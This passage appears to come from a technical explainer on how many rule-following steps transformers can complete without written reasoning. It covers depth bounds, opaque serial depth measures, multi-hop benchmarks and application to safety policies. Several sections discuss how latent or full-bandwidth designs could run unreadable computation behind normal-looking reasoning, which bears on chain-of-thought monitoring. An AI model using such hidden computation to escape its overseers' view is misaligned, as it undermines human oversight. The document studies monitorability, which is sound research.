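By this count, a 32-layer model can handle any set of branching rules with up to 128 statements, and an 80-layer model can handle about two billion. But the construction needs $n^3$ filler tokens as working space, or about 2.1 million for 128 statements. Some of its attention heads must also attend to later positions, which most chat models do not allow. The result shows that depth is not the obstacle for branching rules, but it does not show that a model of ordinary size can handle 128 statements in a single pass.

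Merrill and Sabharwal repeat the same two layers more times for longer inputs, making the total number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. The TC0 bound on a single pass assumes a fixed number of layers, so it does not cover these log-depth transformers.

Log-depth transformers can also track where items end up after a series of shuffles, as in the shell game. In theory, doubling the sequence length takes four more layers if each layer has its own weights. The models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained on shuffles of five items needed about 4.8 more layers per doubling. Doubling the width instead let the models track only about seven more shuffles.

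The order in which the rules appear can make a difference as well. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, estimated that $L$ attention layers allow somewhere between $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ steps. Their exact bounds on the maximum number of steps $S$ are

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}.$$

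Five layers therefore allow between 15 and 40 steps. The lower figure matches the $k$-hop theorem. The powers of three come from favourable orders, in which a stretch of the chain appears after both of its neighbours in the text and can merge with both in the same layer. The upper bound is only about half of $3^{L-1}$ because some of the steps that the final position collects lead up to the question instead of onward from it.

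These bounds apply only to transformers whose first layer joins each condition to its conclusion and whose later layers merge any positions that share a statement, without losing information. Merging without loss requires a wide model. A transformer that used another method could exceed the upper bound. In the experiments, three-layer models solved three-step chains almost perfectly if they were wide enough. They solved four-step chains reliably only when the rules came in a favourable order, and failed on five-step chains even then, as the formula predicts.

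### Why doubling fails when rules have several conditions

Doubling works because two single-condition rules combine into another single-condition rule. For example, "A implies B" and "B implies C" give "A implies C". If each rule has two conditions, the combined rule can have three. "A and P imply B" and "B and Q imply C" give "A, P and Q imply C", which can't be used until P and Q are both established.

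If P and Q are plain facts in the prompt, an early layer can check them, which leaves a chain of single-condition rules. The extra conditions in the health assistant's policy (a dosing question, no consent on file) are facts of this kind, so doubling still works for all four steps.

The shortcut stops working when the other conditions have to be derived too, because the number of conditions it must cover can double with each step. Suppose an assistant may discuss lethal doses only with a clinician on a hospital platform. A clinician must have a verified licence and a current employer, and a hospital platform must have a signed agreement and a recent audit. A shortcut across these two steps has four conditions. If each of those depends on two more, a shortcut across three steps has eight. At that rate, a shortcut across eight steps has 256.

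Alternative rules further increase the number of possible derivations. If each conclusion can be reached by two different rules, each with two conditions, there are two ways to establish a conclusion at depth one, eight at depth two and 128 at depth three. When every rule has a single condition, a table of all possible shortcuts among $n$ statements has only $n^2$ entries, one for each pair. If rules have several conditions, the table would need entries for sets of statements, and $n$ statements have $2^n$ subsets.

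A cleverer method than combining rules probably would not help. Deciding what follows from Horn rules is P-complete, and log-depth transformers can solve only problems in NC, the class solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth is at most a fixed power of $\log n$. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers whose depth grows as $\log n$, or even as any fixed power of $\log n$, cannot solve the Horn problem unless NC equals P, which most theorists doubt.

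That leaves ordinary forward chaining, where each round takes a roughly constant number of layers. The number of steps then grows in proportion to the number of layers. This is far slower than doubling the steps with each round, but it may be enough for published safety rules, which nest about four or five steps deep. If a round took five layers (an arbitrary figure), a 60-layer model could complete twelve rounds.

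### The serial depth of real models

Layers are an awkward unit for comparing real models because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposed a more precise measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a token of written reasoning.

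The depth calculation treats the model as a circuit of simple gates that each take at most two numbers, so adding 1,024 numbers takes ten levels. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

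Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models by hand. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related model, used an automatic calculator for the newer Gemma 4 series.

| Gemma 3 model | Depth, at most | Gemma 4 model | Depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4,490 | E2B | 8,978 |
| 4B | 6,206 | E4B | 10,886 |
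| 12B | 8,754 | 31B | 13,750 |
| 27B | 11,662 | 26B A4B | 21,235 |

The two series are not directly comparable, because the calculator overestimated the depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28 percent. The figures also don't measure rule steps. Each of Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers accounts for roughly 170 levels, most of which are used to add up long lists of numbers. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only eight levels to this model's total.

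Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B on the same calculator, but it had just 28 layers and they measured it at only 512 tokens. In the Gemma 4 figures, by contrast, the deepest model, 26B A4B, is the mixture-of-experts one.

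Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since published a stricter definition of what counts as readable in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). They call their measure NLS depth. A model's tokens count as readable if they got their meaning from pre-training on human-made text, code or images, and the developer has not added other kinds of output or retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other type of data. Reasoning garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. This is debatable, but it allows a company to work out a model's depth before training it.

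For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens,

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Gemma 3 1B has a width of 1,152 and accepts up to 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. Sheffield and colleagues' detailed count is 1,954, less than half of the earlier figure of 4,490 for the same model, because their counting rules let each gate compute more. Depth figures are therefore useful only for comparison with others from the same method.

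Pointer doubling is also harder in Gemma 3 1B because attention in 22 of its 26 layers reaches back only 512 tokens. If two linked rules are several pages apart in a policy, only the other four layers can connect them in one jump.

Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open models, NLS depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers split it between larger models and more data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years. At that rate, if today's models can carry out five steps of a rule with several conditions in a single pass, models a year later would carry out about six.

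No open model that uses written reasoning has an NLS depth above 17,000. Two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high NLS depths for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a form of recurrent attention, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a real but moderate increase in how much the model could work out without writing it down. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure to a flaw in their measure. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a long normalisation procedure on only 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 levels in total but could hardly contain any reasoning.

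OpenAI has said little about the depth of its models. In September 2026, The Information reported that the company's Astra model uses recurrent depth. *Astra*, by the blogger Reece (2026), describes this as running information through the same block of layers several times. The report alarmed some AI safety experts, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

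That leaves room for some looping, but not for dozens of loops through a full-sized stack. It also doesn't give a layer count, because it is a ratio to GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI has never published. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Even then, it could carry out only two or three times as many steps by forward chaining.

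### Designs that would change the bound

When a standard transformer finishes a pass, only the token it produced goes back to the lowest layer. Newer designs also send back activations, the lists of numbers that the layers work on. Activations can hold far more information than a token, but people cannot read them directly.

| Design | What goes back for further processing | Depth between readable steps |
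|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Tokens | 1 pass |
| Looped, whole stack run $r$ times per token | Activations, before the model picks a token | $r$ passes |
| Latent reasoning with $m$ steps | Activations instead of tokens | $m$ passes |
| Full-bandwidth, $t$ tokens | Tokens and activations | Up to $t$ passes |
| Long-term memory made of activations | Activations from earlier conversations | No fixed limit |

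A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than current ones. A stack of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary stack of 120. The TC0 bound still applies with any fixed number of loops, although the model can handle longer chains before it fails. The bound no longer applies if the number of loops can grow with the problem, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Sheffield and colleagues also describe a looped variant in which layers at different depths share their stored attention data. Its depth would grow with every token the model writes.

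COCONUT, a latent reasoning design from Meta, feeds the last layer's activations straight back into the first layer, so a thousand reasoning steps make the computation a thousand times as deep as a single pass. Such a model could apply one round of rules per step, much as a standard model can when it writes out its reasoning, but nobody could read the intermediate conclusions. If it misclassified a user as an adult in the second step, the mistake would show only in the answer.

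Full-bandwidth transformers write ordinary tokens and pass activations along with them. They can therefore produce normal-looking written reasoning while a second, unreadable computation runs through the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues count this longer, hidden path toward NLS depth, so even fairly small models of this type have a much greater NLS depth than the largest open models with written reasoning.

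How much opaque serial depth a design adds can depend on whether people can learn to read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and activations from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues put its opaque serial depth at 608,016 if the activations count as unreadable, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut the figure to about a third.

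Engels and colleagues then limited DiffusionGemma's activations to a mixture of the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Performance also held up when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 percent, most of which were guesses at the final text or close to it. If such states count as readable, DiffusionGemma is only 1.1 times as deep as the corresponding Gemma 4 model. They caution that this depends on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the states of later models harder to read.

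## How many steps do trained models manage without writing them down?

In a single pass, the largest open models of 2026 can reliably follow about three steps if the prompt supplies the facts and each fact leads to only one other. If the steps branch or the models have to recall the facts, the models often fail at two steps. In theory, a handful of layers is enough for a dozen steps, so the shortfall probably comes more from training than from having too few layers. The clearest evidence of this comes from small models trained only on rule chains.

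### Small models trained on Horn rules

A model can score well on randomly generated logic problems by counting rules instead of reasoning, because a statement is more likely to follow if there are many rules, and more likely still if many of them have it as their conclusion. To prevent this, Vompa and Tammet generated pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. If the statement followed from the rules, a program deleted rules or facts until it no longer did, and usually added others that didn't change the new answer, to keep the totals similar. If the statement did not follow, the program added one rule that completed a proof and deleted another with the same conclusion.

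The correlation between the right answer and the number of rules fell from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules that conclude the statement in question fell from 0.49 to 0.13. Because the second correlation still leaves a small clue, Vompa and Tammet trained the models on random rule sets but tested them mainly on layered ones, where clues learned from random sets are less useful. In layered sets, statements belong to ordered levels, and distractor rules hide the order.

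The models also had advantages that chat models mostly lack. Every position in the problem could attend to every other, and labels marked each token as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Each model was trained both to answer each problem directly and to write out a derivation, but it produced each output without access to the other.

The table shows the accuracy of direct answers at a rule depth of five, on random rule sets. Guessing would score 50 percent.

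| Layers | One condition per rule | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Vompa and Tammet assume that each layer can do one lookup across the whole text, so a model that applies rules round by round would need at least as many layers as the rule depth. At depth five, the models with two or four layers had fewer layers than that, and they did only a little better than guessing when each rule had three conditions. They did much better with one condition per rule, as one would expect if they used something like pointer doubling.

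The eight-layer model's internal states fit this explanation. With single-condition rules, the right answer became readable after roughly as many layers as the logarithm of the rule depth. With three conditions per rule, it took about as many layers as there were steps.

Having more layers than steps does not guarantee success, however. On layered rule sets of depth six, the eight-layer model scored only 62 percent.

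### From 8 to 128 layers

Vompa and Tammet then trained deeper models on the same data, which covered rule depths up to six. The table compares direct answers with answers after a written derivation, on layered rule sets with up to 30 statements.

| Layers | Depth 0–6, direct | Depth 0–6, written | Depth 7–12, direct | Depth 7–12, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
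| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

In models with 48 or more layers, direct answers were at most one percentage point less accurate than answers with the steps written out at every reasoning depth covered in training, up to six. Adding attention heads helped much less than adding layers. Quadrupling the eight-layer model's heads raised its accuracy from 85.7 to 90.6 percent, while quadrupling its layers raised it to 99.6 percent.

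Forty-eight layers is still a lot for six steps if one layer per step should be enough. Vompa and Tammet do not have a full explanation, but they suspect that the models combine forward chaining with merging rules into shortcuts, which takes more resources when rules have several conditions.

At depths 7 to 12, direct answers matched written ones in only one case, on random rule sets with up to 60 statements. The 16-layer model had more layers than any of these problems had steps, yet it scored only 60 percent, so its errors cannot be due simply to a lack of layers. It seems to have learned a procedure that works for about six steps but that it cannot keep repeating. The 128-layer model scored 93 percent, but accuracy rose unevenly with the number of layers (a 96-layer model scored 78 percent). The 128-layer model's accuracy also fell to 78 percent when the problems had up to 60 statements.

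The training method mattered as much as the number of layers. When Vompa and Tammet trained a 32-layer model on answers alone, its accuracy at depths up to six was 61.6 percent, compared with 99.6 percent when it was also trained to write out the derivations. The architecture was the same, so the model could represent the solution in both cases, but it learned the solution only with the added training.

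Reusing layers also helped at depths up to six. A single layer run eight times scored 96 percent, compared with 89 percent for eight separate layers, presumably because a reused layer has to apply the same kind of step each time. The looped model had no advantage at depths 7 to 12.

### Networks and chains in the prompt

Companies do not train their chatbots mainly on Horn rules, so general-purpose models need separate tests. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. Its most detailed results are for three large models: DeepSeek, Kimi (from the Chinese company Moonshot) and Nemotron (from Nvidia).

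One part of the benchmark uses random networks of 50 to 60 nodes. Each node has about three links, which the prompt lists in the form "AB-CD, YE-LY". The model answers a question about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node. Only the shortest route counts, so a direct neighbour is never two hops away, even if a longer route also reaches it.

| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
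|---|---|---|---|
| Name one such node | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| Count them | 43–69% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| List them all | 71–100% | at most 12% | at most 12% |

The models could also check with 93 to 100 percent accuracy whether a given node was one hop away. At three hops they scored 49 to 56 percent, about the same as random guessing. The other 12 models followed the same pattern.

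Naming a node two hops away may be even harder for the models than the table suggests. In a network of this size, about eight nodes are two hops from a typical starting point, so a random guess would be right about 14 percent of the time. The weakest of the three models scored below that.

The other part of the benchmark uses chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two hops, one to the director and one to the birth year. Detkov and colleagues left out chains where a direct link skips from the first item to a later one, because a model could answer those without combining every fact. For the prompt-only test, they replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

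All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions. Accuracy fell quickly beyond three hops. Kimi, the best of them, scored 99 percent at three hops, 81 at four, 58 at five and 29 at six. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

Kimi kept 82 percent of its accuracy from three hops to four, 72 percent from four to five, and 50 percent from five to six. A constant error rate would cut accuracy by the same proportion at every hop. The pattern fits a limit on depth better than independent mistakes, although the drop is too gradual to put the limit at a particular hop.

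### Why chains last longer than networks

Detkov and colleagues do not explain why the models handle three hops in a chain but fail at two in a network, though the design of the two tasks suggests an answer.

In a Wikidata chain, each step has exactly one continuation, and the question specifies which relation to follow. For example, a film has one listed director, and the director has one birth year. Attention can pick out one fact at each step and pass on one result.

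In a network, the starting node has about three neighbours, each with links of its own. To count or list the nodes two hops away, the model has to follow every branch, merge duplicates, and exclude the starting node and its neighbours. To name just one node, it could follow a single branch, but the question doesn't specify which. If attention spreads over all three neighbours, the next layer gets a mixture of them instead of one node to continue from. The links also work in both directions, so the model has to look for each label on either side of the hyphen.

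Models also struggle with rule sets that have several conditions. Vompa and Tammet gave their Horn-rule problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters and asked for only the answer. On layered rule sets, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level of guessing, from depth two onwards. On random rule sets, it fell below 70 percent beyond depth two. One of these models, Qwen 3, scored over 90 percent when it could write out its steps, so it understood the task.

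Safety policies can resemble either kind of task. The health assistant's four rules form a chain. A policy is more like a network if being a minor triggers five rules, some of which cancel others. The three-hop result is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a branching policy of the same depth.

### Facts that the model has to remember

Accuracy was much lower when the models had to recall the facts from memory. Detkov and colleagues first asked each model the individual questions and kept only the chains in which it knew every fact. Even so, the three large models answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly. On questions with four or more hops, they scored at most 12 percent.

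In a third test, the prompt stated the facts using real names, so the models could use both the text and their memory. At six hops they scored 36 to 71 percent, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. The higher scores may not mean that the models followed more steps. Real names have associations that invented names lack, and these may help a model rule out wrong answers.

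When a test uses real facts, the model may have read the combined answer in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. For 450 of the 693 fictional couples, the training data also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so the models had many examples of the task.

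On the other 243 couples, the models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing. Without writing, their accuracy was at chance. For the two models whose internal probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the correct city was no more likely than one picked at random from the other answers.

The result depended on how the models had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among facts about ten unrelated couples. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked about that person. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. It gave the real-world fact correctly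 only about 65 percent of the time, so it answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it had both facts.

Models can combine facts they learned separately, but not reliably. Tests with real facts may overstate this ability, but Balesni and colleagues warn that tests with invented facts may understate it, because models learn those facts in a short burst of extra training, which differs from how they pick up most of their knowledge.

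### A skill that training teaches late

Small models with only general training can fail at two-hop reasoning even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, including both transformers and recurrent designs, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. The training data was a high-quality collection of filtered and machine-rewritten web text, and most of the models were trained on a trillion tokens. The test consisted of three birth years ("Ann was born in 1987"), three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and a question about Bob.

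Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent. Without any extra text, every model scored within five points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50 percent. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99 percent of the time, so their errors came from the second hop.

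These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They were also trained on much less text than commercial models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The result is therefore compatible with the perfect two-hop scores of much larger models on Wikidata chains in the prompt. It suggests that the skill comes from scale and suitable training data, and that enough layers alone are not sufficient.

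The 8-billion-parameter models had 32 layers, and theory requires only three for two hops. Allen-Zhu argues that whether a model can learn a skill matters far more than whether its architecture can express it. In earlier experiments with models under 100 million parameters, transformers did learn multi-hop lookups when the training data contained plenty of them. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, because later training tends to sharpen existing skills rather than add missing ones.

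Vompa and Tammet's results with 32-layer models suggest the same. In both studies, the models had enough layers, but whether they could use them depended on what they were trained on.

### What goes wrong between the two facts

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model that knows both facts cannot combine them. They are not mutually exclusive.

A model may fail a two-step question because it finds the first fact too late to look up the second. To name the spouse of the person who performed "Imagine", it has to identify John Lennon and then recall who his wife is. If it identifies Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, the single pass has already gone past the layer it needs. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment that tested this by copying the model's internal state from a later layer back into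 an earlier one, so that the earlier layers could use the first fact. The model then corrected up to 66 percent of its wrong answers.

Bad timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. If models stored facts at random depths, the order would be right about half the time and accuracy should be above chance, but Balesni and colleagues found accuracy at chance level. They also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones. This did not help, and neither did rewarding the model for representing the middle fact partway through the forward pass.

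Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves the middle fact in the wrong form. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the internal representation it uses for output may not work as an input. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model reads the name back as an ordinary input token.

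*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained on made-up facts. The training data contained every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop questions. The model could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had been the second step in other two-hop questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

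The cause was how the layers divided the work. In a two-hop question, the model had usually found the middle item by layer five. For a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by then, so the upper layers only had to learn to pass it to the output. A two-hop question required the upper layers to look up a second fact, and they had never learned to do this for facts that appeared only on their own.

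Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The second half of the forward pass could then use the same lookups as the first, and the model answered all types of two-hop question. Looped designs may therefore help with rule chains both by allowing more steps and by making knowledge learned for one step available at the next.

On longer chains, however, models do not always seem to go through the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions about real facts with up to four hops. They translated the internal states at each layer into words to see when each item became readable. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate item, at layer 5.6. Two-hop questions did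 not show this reversal.

Liu and colleagues think the lower layers recall many facts related to the question at once, and the upper layers select an answer from them. If so, a correct answer does not prove that the model followed the chain. Selecting answers this way would be risky for rules with exceptions. A model that has learned to associate school accounts and dosing questions with refusals could be right on every ordinary case and still wrongly refuse in an emergency.

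### How unwritten reasoning is improving

Newer models are better at combining remembered facts. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, and 18 percent when it didn't. With the numbers, it scored 60 percent on two-hop questions, where GPT-4 had scored about 10 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that hidden written reasoning inflated its scores.

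Counting to 300 before answering can help a model with an unrelated question. Brauer and colleagues studied this effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using dots, numbers or letters as filler between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. On two-hop questions, such as asking for the last letter of an Indian state's capital, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61 to 70 percent.

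The filler appears to help by giving the model more positions to work with in parallel. It adds no depth, as with padded transformers, because a dot, unlike a written reasoning step, carries no intermediate result. The internal states in the equation problems support this, since the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with or without filler, but were spread across more positions with it. Models can apparently run out of working space before they run out of layers, so a failure without filler does not always mean that they have reached their maximum depth.

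The filler positions contribute to the answer. When Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data at those positions from one problem into another, the model's answer often changed. They also recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases by translating the internal states into words and having another language model interpret them. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both numbers were usually present inside the model, but their sum was not.

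Two studies indicate that the improvement extends to the latest models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues' OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which fits Allen-Zhu's view that models acquire the skill mainly in pretraining. A depth limit measured on one generation of models may therefore be too low for the next.

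### Rules in the prompt and rules learned in training

A model may combine two unfamiliar rules given in the prompt more reliably than two rules it learned separately and never practised using together.

Suppose a company trains a model on one document that says school accounts belong to minors and another that says minors get restricted mode. The model may be able to recite both rules and still fail to restrict a school account when it answers without writing out its steps. Before Zhang and colleagues changed their model's layers, it could combine two facts only if it had already used the second one as a second step in other questions. This suggests including safety training cases where the model has to work out that a user is a minor before it applies the rules for minors, as well as cases that state the user's age. The rule that school accounts belong to minors may not need this kind of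 practice.

A company that puts both rules in the prompt has a better chance, but the margin is small at the depth of published policies. The health assistant's chain has four steps, and Kimi, the best of the three large models, got 19 percent of four-hop chains wrong even though the prompt contained every fact and each fact had only one continuation. A rule with several conditions would probably be harder. However, a real assistant uses the same few rules repeatedly, and its developer can test it on them.

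The safest option for a model that has to answer immediately is to shorten the chain. The developer can add the combined rule to the prompt, for example "decline dosing questions from school accounts unless consent is on file or there is an emergency". This reduces four steps to one, but someone has to update the combined rule whenever one of the original rules changes. Repeating learned rules in the prompt may also help, since the models did much better when facts appeared both in training and in the prompt.

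Many deployments combine facts from the prompt with rules learned in training. A developer's prompt might say that all users are students at a primary school, while the rules about children come from training. Detkov and colleagues did not test chains that begin in the prompt and continue in memory. The closest evidence comes from Balesni and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 8B on combining a new fact with a familiar one. It succeeded about 20 percent of the time, but the new fact also came from training. Larger models would probably do better, and a rule about children is probably far more familiar to them than the creator of Scala.

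## What does writing out the steps add in theory?

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to fit every step into one pass. In theory, even a single-layer transformer can follow a rule chain of any depth if it has room to write out the steps. However, the number of written steps has to grow with the problem, and neither filler text nor a vote among many short answers can replace them.

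### Why written tokens add depth

Suppose a health assistant with 32 layers needs 25 of them to work out that a school account belongs to a minor. In a single pass, it has seven layers left for the remaining rules in the chain. If it writes "the user is a minor", those words become input to the first layer, and the model can use all 32 layers on the next rule. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

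Later passes can also use attention to read what earlier passes computed, but only in higher layers than the one that computed it. A result from layer 25, for example, is available to later positions only from layer 26 upwards, however many tokens later they come. The model can use that result in its lower layers only if it writes it out as a token. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can therefore apply up to $L(T+1)$ layers in sequence, or 1,632 for 32 layers and 50 tokens.

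### How far a given number of steps goes

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer can compute when the number of tokens it writes grows at different rates with the prompt length, $n$.

| Written tokens | What the model can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | Counting flagged messages |
| About $\log n$ | At most L | No known benefit |
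| About $n$ | Includes everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve | Tracking cups in a shell game |
| About $n^2$ | Includes reachability in networks of one-way links | Branching rules with one condition each |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P | Horn rules with several conditions |

Writing out a logarithmic number of steps, about 13 for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Li and colleagues lowered the upper bound from L to TC0 for models that use fixed-point numbers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) also gives TC0. In the proof, a circuit checks all possible chains in parallel, finds the one the model would write, and reads off the answer. This is feasible because the number of possible chains is a fixed power of the prompt length $n$. For example, if each written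 token is a 0 or a 1, there are only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible chains of 13 tokens.

In theory, any fixed number of written steps also adds no power, because a model with more layers could do the same work in one pass. This can be misleading for an existing model, whose number of layers is already set. Writing out four conclusions gives a 32-layer model several times as much depth for a four-step policy, even though it doesn't move the model into a larger complexity class.

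The results for longer chains rely on Turing machines, theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape and move one cell at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can simulate one machine step with each written token. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then reads the symbol from the latest token written at that position.

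In the other direction, a program can reproduce everything the transformer does by comparing each position with all the earlier ones. If $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens, then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about that many steps, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. If $t(n)$ can be any fixed power of $n$, both bounds become P.

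This general method is slow. For branching rules in a 10,000-token policy, the model would have to write $n^2$, or 100 million, tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider that many passes through a large model impractical. Their transformers also differ from real ones in how they normalise numbers and distribute attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine too, if the chain has no length limit.

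### One logic gate per token

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, each of which gives the output of one gate. This works even if the model stores every number with a fixed number of bits.

The rule "decline if the user is a minor and has no consent on file" needs two gates. A NOT gate reverses the consent bit, and an AND gate combines the result with the minor bit. For a minor without consent, the model writes 1 (no consent) and then 1 (decline). For each gate, attention fetches the inputs from the prompt or from earlier written tokens, and the small network at that position computes the output. The circuit can have any depth, because the length of the chain depends only on the number of gates.

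In this example, the rule is part of the model, because the numbers that mark each position also describe the circuit's wiring. This makes it more like a rule learned in training than a rule in a prompt. Circuits can also take their rules from the prompt, but they need many more gates.

### Forward chaining with one layer

In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2025) designed a one-layer transformer with a single attention head that reads Horn rules from its input and completes one round of forward chaining with each written step. They encode each rule over $n$ statements as two lists of $n$ bits, the first marking its conditions and the second its conclusions. They encode a set of facts as a rule without conditions.

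The health assistant's first four rules involve seven statements. The bits below stand for, in order, a school account, a dosing question, no consent on file, a minor, restricted mode, consent required, and decline.

| Row | Conditions ($\alpha$) | Conclusions ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1000000 | 0001000 |
| Rule 2 | 0001000 | 0000100 |
| Rule 3 | 0100100 | 0000010 |
| Rule 4 | 0010010 | 0000001 |
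| Facts | 0000000 | 1110000 |

Let $s$ be the latest list of established statements. The attention head gives row $j$ the score

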